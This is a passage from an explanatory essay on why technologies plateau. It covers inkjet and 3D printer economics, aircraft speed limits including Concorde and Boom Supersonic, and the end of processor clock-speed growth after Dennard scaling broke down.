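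A rival could win customers by charging a fair price for both printer and ink, as Kodak tried to do. *Kodak's New Printer Is a Good Start* (Mossberg, 2007) reports that Kodak's printers started at $149.99, when others cost less than $100, but a black cartridge was only $9.99. Kodak announced in 2012 that it would stop selling home inkjets, but it had already gone bankrupt that year as its film business collapsed, so its exit is poor evidence that cheap ink couldn't work. The exit does suggest that the offer was not attractive enough to rescue the company.

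### Fewer printers sold

Tickets, forms and photographs have moved to phones, and the market for printers is shrinking. IDC's *Hardcopy Peripherals Market Insights* (2026) reports that worldwide shipments of printers and copiers fell 2.6% in 2025, to just under 78.3 million. *Ink Tank Growth a Bright Spot in Q2* (Tan and Wilbur, 2026) reports that shipments in the second quarter of 2026 fell 7.0% from a year earlier, to 17.2 million. Third-quarter shipments rose 2.6% from a year earlier, to 19.4 million, though IDC attributes some of the rise to delayed deliveries and to dealers stocking up before price increases. Shipments over the two quarters combined were about 2% lower than in the same months of 2025.

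These totals include office machines. HP reports consumer and commercial printing separately. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, its consumer printing revenue fell 9% and its commercial printing revenue fell 4%, according to Image Magazine's *Revenue up as HP releases 2025 Full Year and Q4 Results*. A year later, HP's total printing revenue fell another 1%, to $4.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026).

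Printing is still very profitable. 24/7 Wall St.'s *HP (HPQ) Q4 2026* (2026) reports an operating margin of 19.7% for HP's printing division in that quarter and 3.0% for its computers. HP can keep earning from printers it has already developed, but the decline matters more for a new design, which has to recover its development cost from future buyers.

### A print head as wide as the page

An inkjet would not need a moving carriage if its head covered the whole width of the paper. In March 2007 an Australian company, Silverbrook Research, showed that it could make such a head. *Stealth Inkjet Printer Startup Could Rock Industry* (2007) describes a fixed row of chips with 70,400 nozzles, which sprayed ink as the paper ran underneath. Silverbrook called the technology Memjet and promised a colour printer that would print 60 pages a minute and sell for under $200 by the end of 2008. An analyst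 who had followed the industry for 20 years said he had seen the company's smaller photo printer running and had "never seen anything of this scale".

Memjet's managers also wanted customers to pay more for the print head and less for the ink, as they explained in *Memjet Customers, Roadmap Start Taking Shape* (2007). The printer would have 50 ml ink tanks, compared with 20 ml in HP's cartridges, and refill companies would be welcome. Other brands would build and sell the printers.

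The price rose before any office printer reached the shops. *Memjet print head revolution delayed* reports that Memjet also dropped its home photo printer because sales of such printers were falling and people preferred to have their photos printed elsewhere.

| When | Printer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Promised for homes | under $200 |
| After the delay | Promised | under $400 |
| January 2011 | Expected for offices | $500 to $600 |
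| October 2011 | Lomond EvoJet, on sale in Europe | €849.90 (about $1,160) |

Lenovo sold the first Memjet office printer in 2011, but only in China, according to Hoffman (2011). The European price in the table comes from The Recycler's *EvoJet pricing information revealed* (2011) and includes German sales tax. World of Print's *Memjet* (2012) reports that by the end of 2012 Memjet and Lomond were offering the EvoJet to businesses on contracts of £49 to £149 a month.

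The printer worked, and Expert Reviews' *Lomond EvoJet Office review* gave it five stars and put the cost of a colour page at 2.5p. In the magazine's tests it printed more than 45 pages of text a minute, or nearly 31 in colour. Both speeds were well short of the advertised 60, but several times faster than the DeskJets on sale today.

*Inkjet, laser, Memjet?* (Svensson, 2011) gives three reasons why Memjet wasn't aiming at homes: HP and others subsidised their home printers, speed mattered less to households, and households were printing less. Some arithmetic supports the point about speed. A household that prints ten pages a week would wait a little over an hour a year for a printer that manages 7.5 pages a minute. A printer that manages 60 would save it about an hour a year.

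Cheaper ink was a better reason to buy. Memjet expected to charge about 5 cents a page, against 12 to 25 cents for ordinary inkjets and lasers, so the same household would have saved roughly $36 to $104 a year. A $200 Memjet would have made up its extra cost over a $100 inkjet in one to three years, and a $550 one in four to twelve. The case for buying one for the home therefore depended on the low price, which Memjet never achieved.

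Clogging may have been another problem, because nozzles can clog when idle and a household can go weeks without printing. One Memjet manager called clogging "the Achilles heel of all inkjet printers". The owner of a DeskJet can throw away a clogged head with the cartridge, but a fixed head with 70,400 nozzles is too expensive to throw away.

HP had been working on page-wide heads too. Its first office models, in 2007, started at $18,930, according to *HP Pushes Ink Jet Printing to 70 Pages per Minute* (2007). By 2013 it had brought the price down to $449 with the Officejet Pro X, which used a head called PageWide and printed up to 70 pages a minute. Guinness World Records' *Hewlett-Packard Officejet Pro X551dw takes printer world record* reports a test in which the printer took 7 minutes and 18 seconds to print 500 colour sheets, while two laser printers took more than 23 minutes. HP claimed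 half the running cost of a laser, but it sold the printer to small businesses, not homes.

HP stopped selling PageWide office printers in 2021. In *HP Discontinues PageWide Office Products*, Shaw, Dazo and Bsales (2021) report HP's explanation that laser printers had caught up, after HP cut their energy use by 87% and their cost, size and weight by up to 20% over a decade. Dealers also said that some customers refused to buy the grade of paper PageWide needed for its best results. *A Second Take on HP's Discontinuation of PageWide Office Products*, a later article from the same research firm, Keypoint Intelligence, also cites lower sales than expected, some reliability problems in busy offices and the shift to working from home as reasons.

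A critic quoted in RTM World's *HP Quits Pagewide and Resellers React* was more suspicious, and thought HP saw a printer with low running costs as "destroying their business model". This would fit HP's incentives, but it is one outsider's guess. Weak sales and better lasers are enough to explain the decision, especially as HP kept investing in PageWide for large-format and industrial printing, where customers print enough to value the speed.

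### Ink tanks

The most successful recent improvement in home inkjets is a plastic tank that owners fill from a bottle. The ink flows from the tank to an ordinary moving print head. In 2010, Epson began selling such printers in Indonesia, where people had been fitting their own tanks to cartridge printers.

Tank printers use simple technology, but their makers have to earn money differently. In Consumer Reports' ratings, a Canon tank printer that cost $300 and used $13 bottles of ink became one of the cheapest printers after two and a half years. For a rough comparison, suppose a cartridge printer costs $90 plus 18 cents a page, and a tank printer costs $300 plus 1 cent a page. The tank printer becomes cheaper after about 1,240 pages, which takes 2.4 years at ten pages a week but 12 years at two.

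People who print a lot therefore gain most from switching, and their ink purchases used to pay for everyone else's cheap printers. As they leave, the remaining cartridge customers become less profitable, which gives makers a further reason to push subscriptions and lock out rival ink. Wirth Consulting's *This Week in Imaging* describes a wider industry shift towards ink subscriptions and more expensive printers with large tanks.

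Ink tank printers made up more than half of all inkjet shipments for a third consecutive quarter in the three months to September 2026, according to IDC. Epson, which had committed to them early, led the world in inkjet shipments in the third quarter of 2025, according to Image Magazine's *Epson takes number one market share worldwide for inkjet printers*. One recent model comes with ink that Epson estimates will last up to three years, according to TechRadar's *Best inkjet printers of 2026* (2026). The print head still moves back and forth across the page and can clog. But the cost per page, which makers had little interest in lowering while they made their money from cartridges, fell sharply once they could charge for the printer itself.

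### Home 3D printers

Home 3D printers, which build plastic objects in layers from a melted strand called filament, also had a reputation for not improving. Around 2021 the trade site 3DPrint.com published *Why is 3D Printing Developing at a Snail's Pace?* Its author would have needed to change only one of 18 slides to update a talk from 2009. The article, which also covers industrial machines, blames low investment and companies that developed only their own patented methods, but it acknowledges that filament printers had become much cheaper.

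Home machines then improved quickly. In 2022 Creality's Ender 3, one of the most popular, cost around $200 and usually printed at 50 to 60 mm per second. That year Bambu Lab, a Chinese company founded by former engineers from the drone maker DJI, introduced a printer with a top speed of 500 mm per second for about $1,000. In 2023 it released a smaller one with the same top speed for $299, and later sold it for about $200. A small object that used to take an hour and a half now often takes less than half an hour. The speedup is less than tenfold because the head has to slow down at corners and plastic takes time to melt.

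Much of the gain came from software. When a print head changes direction quickly, the frame shakes and leaves ripples on the object. Newer printers measure the vibration with a motion sensor and adjust the head's movements to cancel it. Hobbyists did this first, with free software. Computing power did help with a mechanical problem here, but the same method wouldn't fix a paper jam or a dry nozzle.

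Makers of 3D printers also had a better reason to improve the machine. Most home models accept any brand of filament, so a company that sold them at a loss couldn't count on recovering the money from plastic. It had to offer a printer that people would pay for. The jump probably came because Bambu Lab spent heavily on a printer that worked without constant adjustment and found plenty of buyers, which forced its rivals to respond. The expiry of an important patent had let many companies into the market, but that happened in 2009, 13 years before the jump, and can't explain it alone. Opinions have been slower to change. In the LWN discussion of July 2025, one commenter still described home-built and open-source 3D printers as slow toys that needed constant attention.

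## Aircraft speed: why records and airliners stopped getting faster

Aircraft speeds are easy to compare, unlike printers' paper feeds, which shoppers can't judge in the store. Governments, airlines and passengers have paid heavily for more speed. The official speed record rose 85-fold between 1906 and 1976, or 6.6% a year, but it hasn't risen since.

| End of | Official record (km/h) | Aircraft | Engine | Gain over the decade |
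|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 77 | Blériot | Piston | – |
| 1919 | 204 | Deperdussin | Piston | 2.6 times |
| 1929 | 576 | Supermarine S.6 | Piston | 2.8 times |
| 1939 | 755 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 1.3 times |
| 1949 | 1,080 | F-86 Sabre | Jet | 1.4 times |
| 1959 | 2,456 | F-106 Delta Dart | Jet | 2.3 times |
| 1969 | 3,332 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 1.4 times |
| 1979 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 1.06 times |

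The table contains two S-curves, one for piston aircraft and one for jets. Speed gains in piston aircraft were already slowing in the 1930s. A propeller's tips spin as well as move forward with the aircraft, so they reach the speed of sound well before the aircraft does. The propeller then wastes much of the engine's power. Jet engines removed that obstacle. The jet plateau started before 1976, since the YF-12A and the SR-71 both came from a Lockheed design that first flew in 1962.

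No crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines has officially flown faster than the SR-71, a US spy plane. Other kinds of aircraft have gone much faster. The crewed, rocket-powered X-15 reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed, air-breathing X-43A reached about 10,900 km/h in 2004.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record in the debate about AI. It says the record stopped rising because ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. But the SR-71, which holds the record, used modified turbojets, and an uncrewed ramjet aircraft had already passed 4,600 km/h in the 1950s.

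The trend had to end at some point. If the record had kept rising 6.6% a year, it would now be almost 90,000 km/h, more than twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. But that doesn't explain why it stopped at 3,530 km/h.

### Drag and heat

Faster aircraft need much more power. At a fixed altitude, and with a fixed drag coefficient (a number for how strongly a shape resists the air), drag grows with the square of speed. The power needed to overcome it grows with the cube:

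**P = ½ × ρ × C × A × v³**

Here ρ is the density of the air, C is the drag coefficient, A is the aircraft's reference area and v is its speed. Doubling the speed takes eight times the power, but the trip lasts half as long, so it uses four times the energy.

Pilots can avoid part of this drag by flying higher. Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, cruised 2.4 times as fast as ordinary jets, at about 17 km, where the air is some 60% thinner than at their typical 11 km. With the same drag coefficient as an ordinary jet at 11 km, Concorde would have had 5.7 times the jet's drag per square metre at that altitude, but only 2.2 times as much at 17 km.

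However, the drag coefficient also changes with speed. Mach 1, the speed of sound, is about 1,060 km/h in the cold air at cruising altitude. Close to Mach 1, the air no longer has time to move out of the way, and shock waves form that add a lot of drag. Airliners cruise at up to about Mach 0.85, just below the speeds at which drag rises steeply. Well above Mach 1, the coefficient falls again, but the shock waves remain. Concorde's lift was about seven times its drag at Mach 2, compared with roughly 17 times for a Boeing 747 at its cruising speed. Concorde's engines were very efficient at Mach 2, which made up for some of the difference.

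Speed also heats the aircraft. When air comes to rest against it, the air's temperature in kelvin is multiplied by 1 + 0.2M², where M is the Mach number. At cruising altitude the air starts at about 217 K (−56 °C).

| Mach number | Speed (km/h) | Temperature of the stopped air | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 900 | −25 °C | Ordinary long-haul jet |
| 1.7 | 1,800 | 69 °C | Overture, a planned airliner |
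| 2.0 | 2,120 | 117 °C | Concorde |
| 2.7 | 2,870 | 260 °C | Boeing 2707, cancelled |
| 3.0 | 3,190 | 334 °C | SR-71 |

National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports that the windows felt warm to a passenger on Concorde's last flight. Concorde's builders could still use an aluminium alloy, but the heat at Mach 3 makes aluminium too weak, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium, which is expensive and hard to machine. The SR-71 also needed a special fuel that wouldn't ignite in the heat, and its tanks leaked on the ground because the panels only fitted tightly once they had warmed up and expanded.

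All of this makes fast flight expensive but not impossible. The SR-71 flew at Mach 3 for more than two decades. In the investment rule, drag and heat raise the cost, C, long before they reduce the chance of success, p, to zero.

### Why air forces stopped paying for speed

Military budgets had paid for most of the jet records, and by the 1960s speed was losing its military value. Bombers and spy planes had relied on speed and height to avoid being shot down. In 1960 a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane at about 21 km. The following year, the US government reduced its program for a Mach 3 bomber, the B-70, to a few research aircraft. Ballistic missiles could deliver a warhead much faster, without a crew.

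Satellites then took over much of the SR-71's work. They circle the Earth at about 27,000 km/h and don't put a pilot at risk. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and the US Air Force first retired the aircraft at the end of the 1980s, largely because of its cost. The newer F-35 fighter has a top speed of about Mach 1.6, because its designers prioritized stealth and sensors.

The speed record for crewed jets stalled while reconnaissance and attack, the jobs that had driven it, moved to faster machines that don't count towards it. A country may have flown a faster crewed jet in secret, but nobody has produced good evidence of this.

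### Concorde and the Boeing 2707

Airliner speeds leveled off even earlier than the speed record. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at about the same speed as a new long-haul jet today. The fuel figures in the table are rough and assume every seat is full.

| Airliner | First service | Cruising speed (km/h) | Litres of fuel per seat per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas DC-7 (propellers) | 1953 | 570 | – |
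| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 900 | 8 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 900 | 5 to 6 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 2,150 | 16 |
| Boeing 787 | 2011 | 900 | under 3 |

In 1962 Britain and France expected to spend about £160 million developing Concorde. By the time it entered service they had spent more than £1 billion, though inflation explains part of the increase. In the late 1960s, sixteen airlines held options on 74 aircraft. An option cost little to cancel, and Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs in January 1973, followed by other airlines. Only British Airways and Air France took delivery of any Concordes, 14 in total.

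Pan Am and TWA decided not to buy Concorde nine months before the oil crisis began, so the crisis, which people often blame, did not cause their decision. It did make Concorde's fuel use a much bigger problem. On a 5,600 km flight, roughly the distance from London to New York, Concorde burned about 900 litres per seat, compared with about 150 for a Boeing 787. If fuel costs $0.80 a litre, the difference is about $600 per seat each way.

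In 1997 some passengers paid $7,995 for a return ticket between New York and London on Concorde, and British Airways made an operating profit on the aircraft in many years. But the airline had paid very little for its fleet, and taxpayers had paid for the aircraft's development. So Concorde could earn more than it cost to run on a few routes, but it didn't come close to repaying its development costs. British Airways and Air France retired it in 2003, after a fatal crash in 2000 and a slump in air travel.

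The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers faster than sound for seven months in 1977 and 1978, although National Geographic calls Concorde the only supersonic passenger jet.

The American rival, the Boeing 2707, would have carried 250 to 300 people at Mach 2.7. Its first design had wings that swung back in flight, but Boeing dropped them in 1968 because the mechanism was too heavy. The government agreed to pay most of the cost of the prototypes, and 26 airlines reserved 122 aircraft. Congress stopped the funding in 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion, and no prototype ever flew.

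The 2707's fuel use can therefore only be estimated. If half of its take-off weight of around 300 tonnes was fuel, about the same share as on Concorde, and it used 85% of that fuel to carry 270 people 6,400 km, it would have burned about 9 litres per seat per 100 km. That is much less than Concorde, because the 2707 was larger, but still much more than a 747.

### Each increase in speed saves less time

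A given increase in speed saves less time when the aircraft is already fast. The times below are for a 5,600 km flight, ignoring take-off and landing.

| Cruising speed (km/h) | Hours of cruise | Hours saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18.7 | – |
| 550 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| 900 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 2,150 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 4,300 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Going from ordinary jets to Concorde added more than three times as much speed as going from propellers to jets, but it saved less time. Doubling Concorde's speed would save only another 1.3 hours, and air brought to a stop against the aircraft would reach roughly 650 °C.

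Passengers also spend time getting to the airport, queuing and waiting for luggage. If this takes five hours, Concorde cuts the whole journey from 11.2 hours to 7.6, or by about a third. The 4,300 km/h aircraft would cut it by only another sixth. Airlines have found cheaper ways to make long flights more bearable, such as flat beds and internet access.

Boeing tested demand for a smaller increase in speed in 2001, when it offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98 and saved about 50 minutes on a 5,600 km flight. Airlines preferred lower fuel bills. Boeing dropped the Sonic Cruiser in 2002 and used much of the same technology to develop the 787. The Sonic Cruiser's failure is better evidence about demand than Concorde's history, because the aircraft needed neither a new kind of engine nor permission to fly supersonically.

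### The sonic boom and the 1973 ban

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a cone of shock waves. People on the ground hear a double bang when the cone passes over them, along the whole supersonic part of the route and not only where the aircraft passes Mach 1. In 1964 the US government had military jets create eight booms a day over Oklahoma City for six months. About a quarter of the residents interviewed said they couldn't learn to live with them.

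The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over US land in 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the decision to surveys that showed public concern about noise. The ban ruled out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which lowered V for any future supersonic airliner.

But the ban can't have been the main reason supersonic airliners failed. It took effect in April 1973, two years after Congress ended the 2707 and three months after Pan Am and TWA gave up Concorde. Airlines already expected restrictions, so the sonic boom probably influenced them before the rule existed. Even so, Concorde also struggled to find buyers for ocean routes, where the ban didn't apply.

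In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban on supersonic flight. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*, reports that the agency published its proposal on 30 June 2026. The proposal would replace the ban with a noise limit, allowing a sonic boom to raise air pressure by at most 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The FAA still has to set take-off and landing noise standards, which are due by mid-2027.

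An aircraft can meet such a limit by flying only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels about 15% faster in the warm air near the ground than at cruising altitude, so the shock waves bend upwards as they descend. In still air, shock waves from an aircraft flying below about Mach 1.15 never reach the ground. On a 4,000 km flight across the United States, flying at Mach 1.15 would save about 70 minutes compared with an ordinary jet. The new rule would therefore allow supersonic flights over land, but mostly by aircraft flying well below their top speed.

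### Supersonic projects in late 2026

NASA is trying to make the sonic boom itself quieter. Its X-59, a single-seat research aircraft, has a long nose and a shape that keeps the shock waves from merging, so people below should hear a soft thump. NASA's *Supersonic!* (2026) reports that it first flew faster than sound on 5 June 2026. A week later it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the conditions for its main tests, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026). NASA next plans to fly it over towns and ask residents what they heard.

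The best-funded attempt at a new supersonic airliner is Overture, from the Colorado company Boom Supersonic. The company's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025) describes an aircraft that would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, with a range of 7,871 km. It would take about half an hour longer than Concorde on a 5,600 km flight, but the air stopped against its surface would be almost 50 °C cooler, which makes the aircraft easier to build. The range is enough to cross the Atlantic but not to fly non-stop from Los Angeles to Tokyo, where speed would save more time.

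The company lists 130 orders and pre-orders and nearly $1 billion in investment. Concorde and the 2707 also had long lists of interested airlines, so the orders are weak evidence that airlines will buy the aircraft.

Engine makers and investors were also skeptical of Overture. Rolls-Royce left the engine project in 2022, and GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take part, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). Boom decided to develop the engine itself and raised money for it at a lower company valuation than before, as the travel blog View from the Wing reported.

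Boom is now also using the core of its engine in a 42-megawatt gas turbine for AI data centres. Aerospace America reports $1.2 billion in turbine orders and quotes the chief executive, Blake Scholl, as saying that turbine profits will pay for the airliner.

Boom Supersonic first tested the core of its prototype engine on 21 November 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). Its smaller demonstrator, the XB-1, had passed Mach 1 in January 2025. But the company hasn't yet run a complete engine or built a full-size Overture. It officially plans to make the first deliveries in 2029. Scott Kirby, who runs United Airlines, one of Boom's first customers, said in October 2026 that "it's going to take longer" (Slashdot, 2026, *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers*).

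Turbine sales may not bring in enough money to develop Overture, which Boom has in the past said would cost $6 billion to $8 billion. Boom's reported orders include 29 turbines for the data centre company Crusoe. If those account for the full $1.2 billion, each costs about $41 million. Boom aims to make 50 a year by 2029, which would bring in about $2.1 billion. Assuming a 20% profit margin, it would earn about $410 million a year, so turbine profits alone would take 15 to 20 years to cover the cost of Overture. But steady profits would make it easier to borrow the rest, and Scholl maintains that the company has all the money it needs.

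### What improved instead

Passenger aircraft have become "far more fuel efficient, safer and cheaper to operate" while hardly getting faster, according to a column in the Taipei Times. New airliners in 2019 burned about 40% less fuel per seat than new ones in 1970. Airlines also fill more seats, so fuel burned per passenger has fallen by roughly 60%.

Safety improved far more. Worldwide, one airline passenger died for about every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The number of boardings per death grew by about 8% a year, faster than the speed record grew during its seven decades of progress.

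Flying also became cheaper. In the United States, the average fare per mile, adjusted for inflation, roughly halved between 1980 and 2019. Better aircraft were part of the reason, but the government had also stopped controlling fares in 1978, and competition increased.

The gains in fuel efficiency have made supersonic travel harder to sell. Many of them came from engines with a very wide fan, which saves fuel at Mach 0.85 by pushing a large amount of air backwards fairly slowly. At Mach 2, such a wide engine would create far too much drag. Supersonic aircraft therefore can't use these engines, and the gap in fuel use has grown. Concorde burned about twice as much fuel per seat as the 707s that airlines flew when its designers started work, and it would burn about six times as much as a 787.

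## Processor clock speed: a physical limit and the way around it

Heat makes both fast aircraft and fast computer processors expensive. A processor's clock is an electrical signal that switches on and off at a steady rate. On each tick, the circuits complete one small step, such as adding two numbers. *Clock speed* is the number of ticks per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks per second. For years the computer industry used clock speed as a stand-in for performance, as London (2004) explained in *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*.

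The table follows desktop chips from Intel, long the largest maker of processors for personal computers. A core is a complete processor, and one chip can hold several.

| Year | Chip | Top clock speed (GHz) | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 8088 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1989 | 486 | 0.025 | 1 |
| 1993 | Pentium | 0.066 | 1 |
| 2000 | Pentium 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2004 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 | 1 |
| 2014 | Core i7-4790K | 4.4 | 4 |
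| 2024 | Core i9-14900KS | 6.2 | 24 |
| 2026 | Core Ultra 7 270K Plus | 5.5 | 24 |

Clock speed rose 760-fold between 1979 and 2004, or about 30% a year, but only about 2.5% a year from 2004 to 2024. Intel (2024) described a 6.2 GHz chip as the world's fastest desktop processor, and its newer chips have lower clock speeds. The next generation, due in February 2027, will reach only 5.5 GHz, according to a leak that Haslam (2026) reported in *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed*. These are peak speeds, which a chip usually reaches on only a few cores at a time. Server processors mostly run at 2 to 4 GHz.

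### Why smaller transistors used to run cool

A signal has to pass through a chain of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, within one tick. Designers can raise the clock speed by making each transistor switch faster, or by shortening the chain so that each tick does less work. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001), who then led chip architecture at Intel, reported that the company had done both and raised clock speed 50-fold over the previous decade. Smaller, faster transistors contributed a factor of about 13 and new designs a factor of about 4.

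Every time a transistor switches, it charges or drains a small store of electricity, and that energy ends up as heat. The power this takes is roughly

**P = C × V² × f**

Here C is the capacitance (the charge the circuit stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. C and V are unrelated to the cost and value in the investment rule. The voltage is squared because raising it moves more charge and puts more energy into each unit of charge.

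Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) showed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. They divided every length and every voltage by the same factor, k. Capacitance then falls by k, and the transistor switches k times as fast. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency, so it changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, or 1/k². Since k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the power per unit of area stays the same. Engineers call this *Dennard scaling*. It gave chip makers more transistors and a faster clock with each generation, while the cooling problem hardly changed.

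A typical generation shrank lengths by a factor of 1.4. The table shows what happens to the heat if the voltage stops falling.

| Change per generation (k = 1.4) | Dennard scaling | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock speed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage | ÷ 1.4 | same | same |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | same |
| Power per transistor | ÷ 2 | same | ÷ 1.4 |
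| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| **Power per unit of area** | **same** | **× 2** | **× 1.4** |

If the voltage stays fixed, power density grows by a factor of k², so it roughly doubles each generation. After five generations, a 100-watt chip would need 3,200 watts. Even if the clock speed also stays fixed, a chip full of active transistors gives off 40% more heat with each generation.

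For years, Intel and its rivals had been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules prescribed. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that clock speed had doubled with each generation, when faster transistors alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.4. As a result, power density grew 30-fold even though voltages were still falling. The chips of 2004 would have had a heat problem even if Dennard scaling had continued, though a less severe one.

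### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should be off, but a little current still leaks through because electrons in a warm chip have a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier.

At room temperature, the leakage shrinks at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts below the threshold, and real transistors need more, say 100. If the threshold is 400 millivolts, a switched-off transistor leaks one ten-thousandth of the current that flows at the threshold. Halving the threshold to 200 millivolts raises the leakage to one hundredth of that current, which is 100 times as much. A chip in 2004 had more than 100 million transistors, so the leakage wasted a lot of power.

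The 60 millivolts depend on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce them. Dennard's team knew this in 1974 and wrote that "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired", although they presented it as a concern for memory chips. They considered lowering the temperature by the same factor as the voltage, but halving the voltage would then mean cooling a chip from room temperature to about −120 °C.

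Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold would have made chips slower, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage is above the threshold. At the best compromise, leakage uses about 30% as much power as switching, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to about 1.3 volts by around 2001, and many processors still use about 1 volt today.

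Current was also leaking through some transistor layers, which were now only five or six atoms thick. IBM's chief chip technologist, Bernard Meyerson, concluded in 2004 that "classical scaling is dead", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*.

### Intel's change of course in 2004

Intel's Gelsinger had already warned in February 2001 that chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade if designs continued on the same path, according to The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). He suggested putting several processors on one chip. But he still predicted in his paper that processors would run at 20 to 30 GHz in 2010. Intel's desktop chips stayed below 4 GHz that year, although his forecast of a billion transistors was about right. He may have wanted to avoid predicting too low,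 because he noted in the paper that Intel's 1989 forecast for 2000 was just over 250 MHz, and processors reached six times that speed.

In May 2004 Intel dropped two planned single-core chips, Tejas for desktops and Jayhawk for servers, to concentrate on dual-core chips (Semiconductor Digest, *Intel drops products, refocuses on “dual core”*, 2004). It also disbanded one of its most advanced design groups, according to a New York Times article by John Markoff quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004). That October it cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium 4, leaving its top clock speed at 3.8 GHz.

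Intel gave different reasons for ending Tejas and Jayhawk. Its president, Paul Otellini, and its chief executive, Craig Barrett, both blamed heat. Otellini told analysts that "you just can't ship desktop processors at 150 W", according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, and Barrett gave his explanation in an interview with Gibson (2004), *Intels Barrett*. But a spokesman told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties had nothing to do with the decision, and that bringing two-core chips forward made more business sense.

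Both explanations can be true. The analyst Dean McCarron pointed out in a report on CDRinfo that Intel could probably have made a 4 GHz chip, since hobbyists were already running Pentium 4s at 6 GHz. But it would have been a poor product. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and if the two rise in proportion, power grows with the cube of clock speed, just as an aircraft's power grows with the cube of its speed at a fixed altitude. At that rate, going from 3.8 to 4 GHz would have taken about 17% more power to make the chip at most 5% faster. The 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 was already rated at 115 watts, so the new one would have needed about 134.

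A faster clock was also becoming less useful, because processors had sped up much more than memory. Gelsinger estimated that a processor could carry out hundreds of instructions in the time it took to fetch one item from main memory. If a program spends half its time waiting for memory, doubling the clock speed makes the program only a third faster.

The power limit has risen since then. The 270K Plus is rated at 125 watts but can draw up to 250 for short periods, according to The FPS Review's *Intel Announces Core Ultra 7 270K Plus at $299*. That peak is well above the 150 watts that Otellini thought impossible to sell. Enthusiasts have pushed Intel chips past 9 GHz by cooling them with liquid helium. Although physics sets a minimum voltage, the maximum clock speed depends on how much power and cooling customers will pay for.

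In 2004, The Register expected Intel to pass 4 GHz in about 2006 (*Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*). But Intel's first mainstream desktop chip with a standard speed of 4 GHz did not come out until 2014.

### More cores, and simpler ones

Because of the cube law, two slower cores can do more work than one fast core on about the same power. Suppose a designer replaces one core with two that run at 80% of its speed and lowers the voltage by 20%. Each uses 0.8³, or about half, of the original power. Together they use about as much power as the original core and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

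Two cores also make better use of a chip's area than one larger core. Intel's Fred Pollack had observed that when a new design took up twice the area of the old one, it was only about 1.4 times as fast. If a designer instead uses the extra area for a second copy of the old core, the chip can do up to twice as much work.

Other companies had already shown that the idea worked. IBM had sold a two-core server chip since 2001, and AMD had shown a two-core version of its Opteron shortly before Intel cancelled the 4 GHz Pentium. The work of switching fell mostly on software companies. Until 2004, an old program ran faster on each new processor without any changes. To benefit from a second core, programmers had to divide a program's work into parts that could run at the same time, and many existing programs hadn't been designed for this.

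Chip makers could save more power by building circuits for one kind of job. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching and interpreting instructions. A circuit that only decodes video can skip most of that. Horowitz's team noted that mobile phones already had separate circuits for many functions, and that the chip stays cool because only a few are active at any time.

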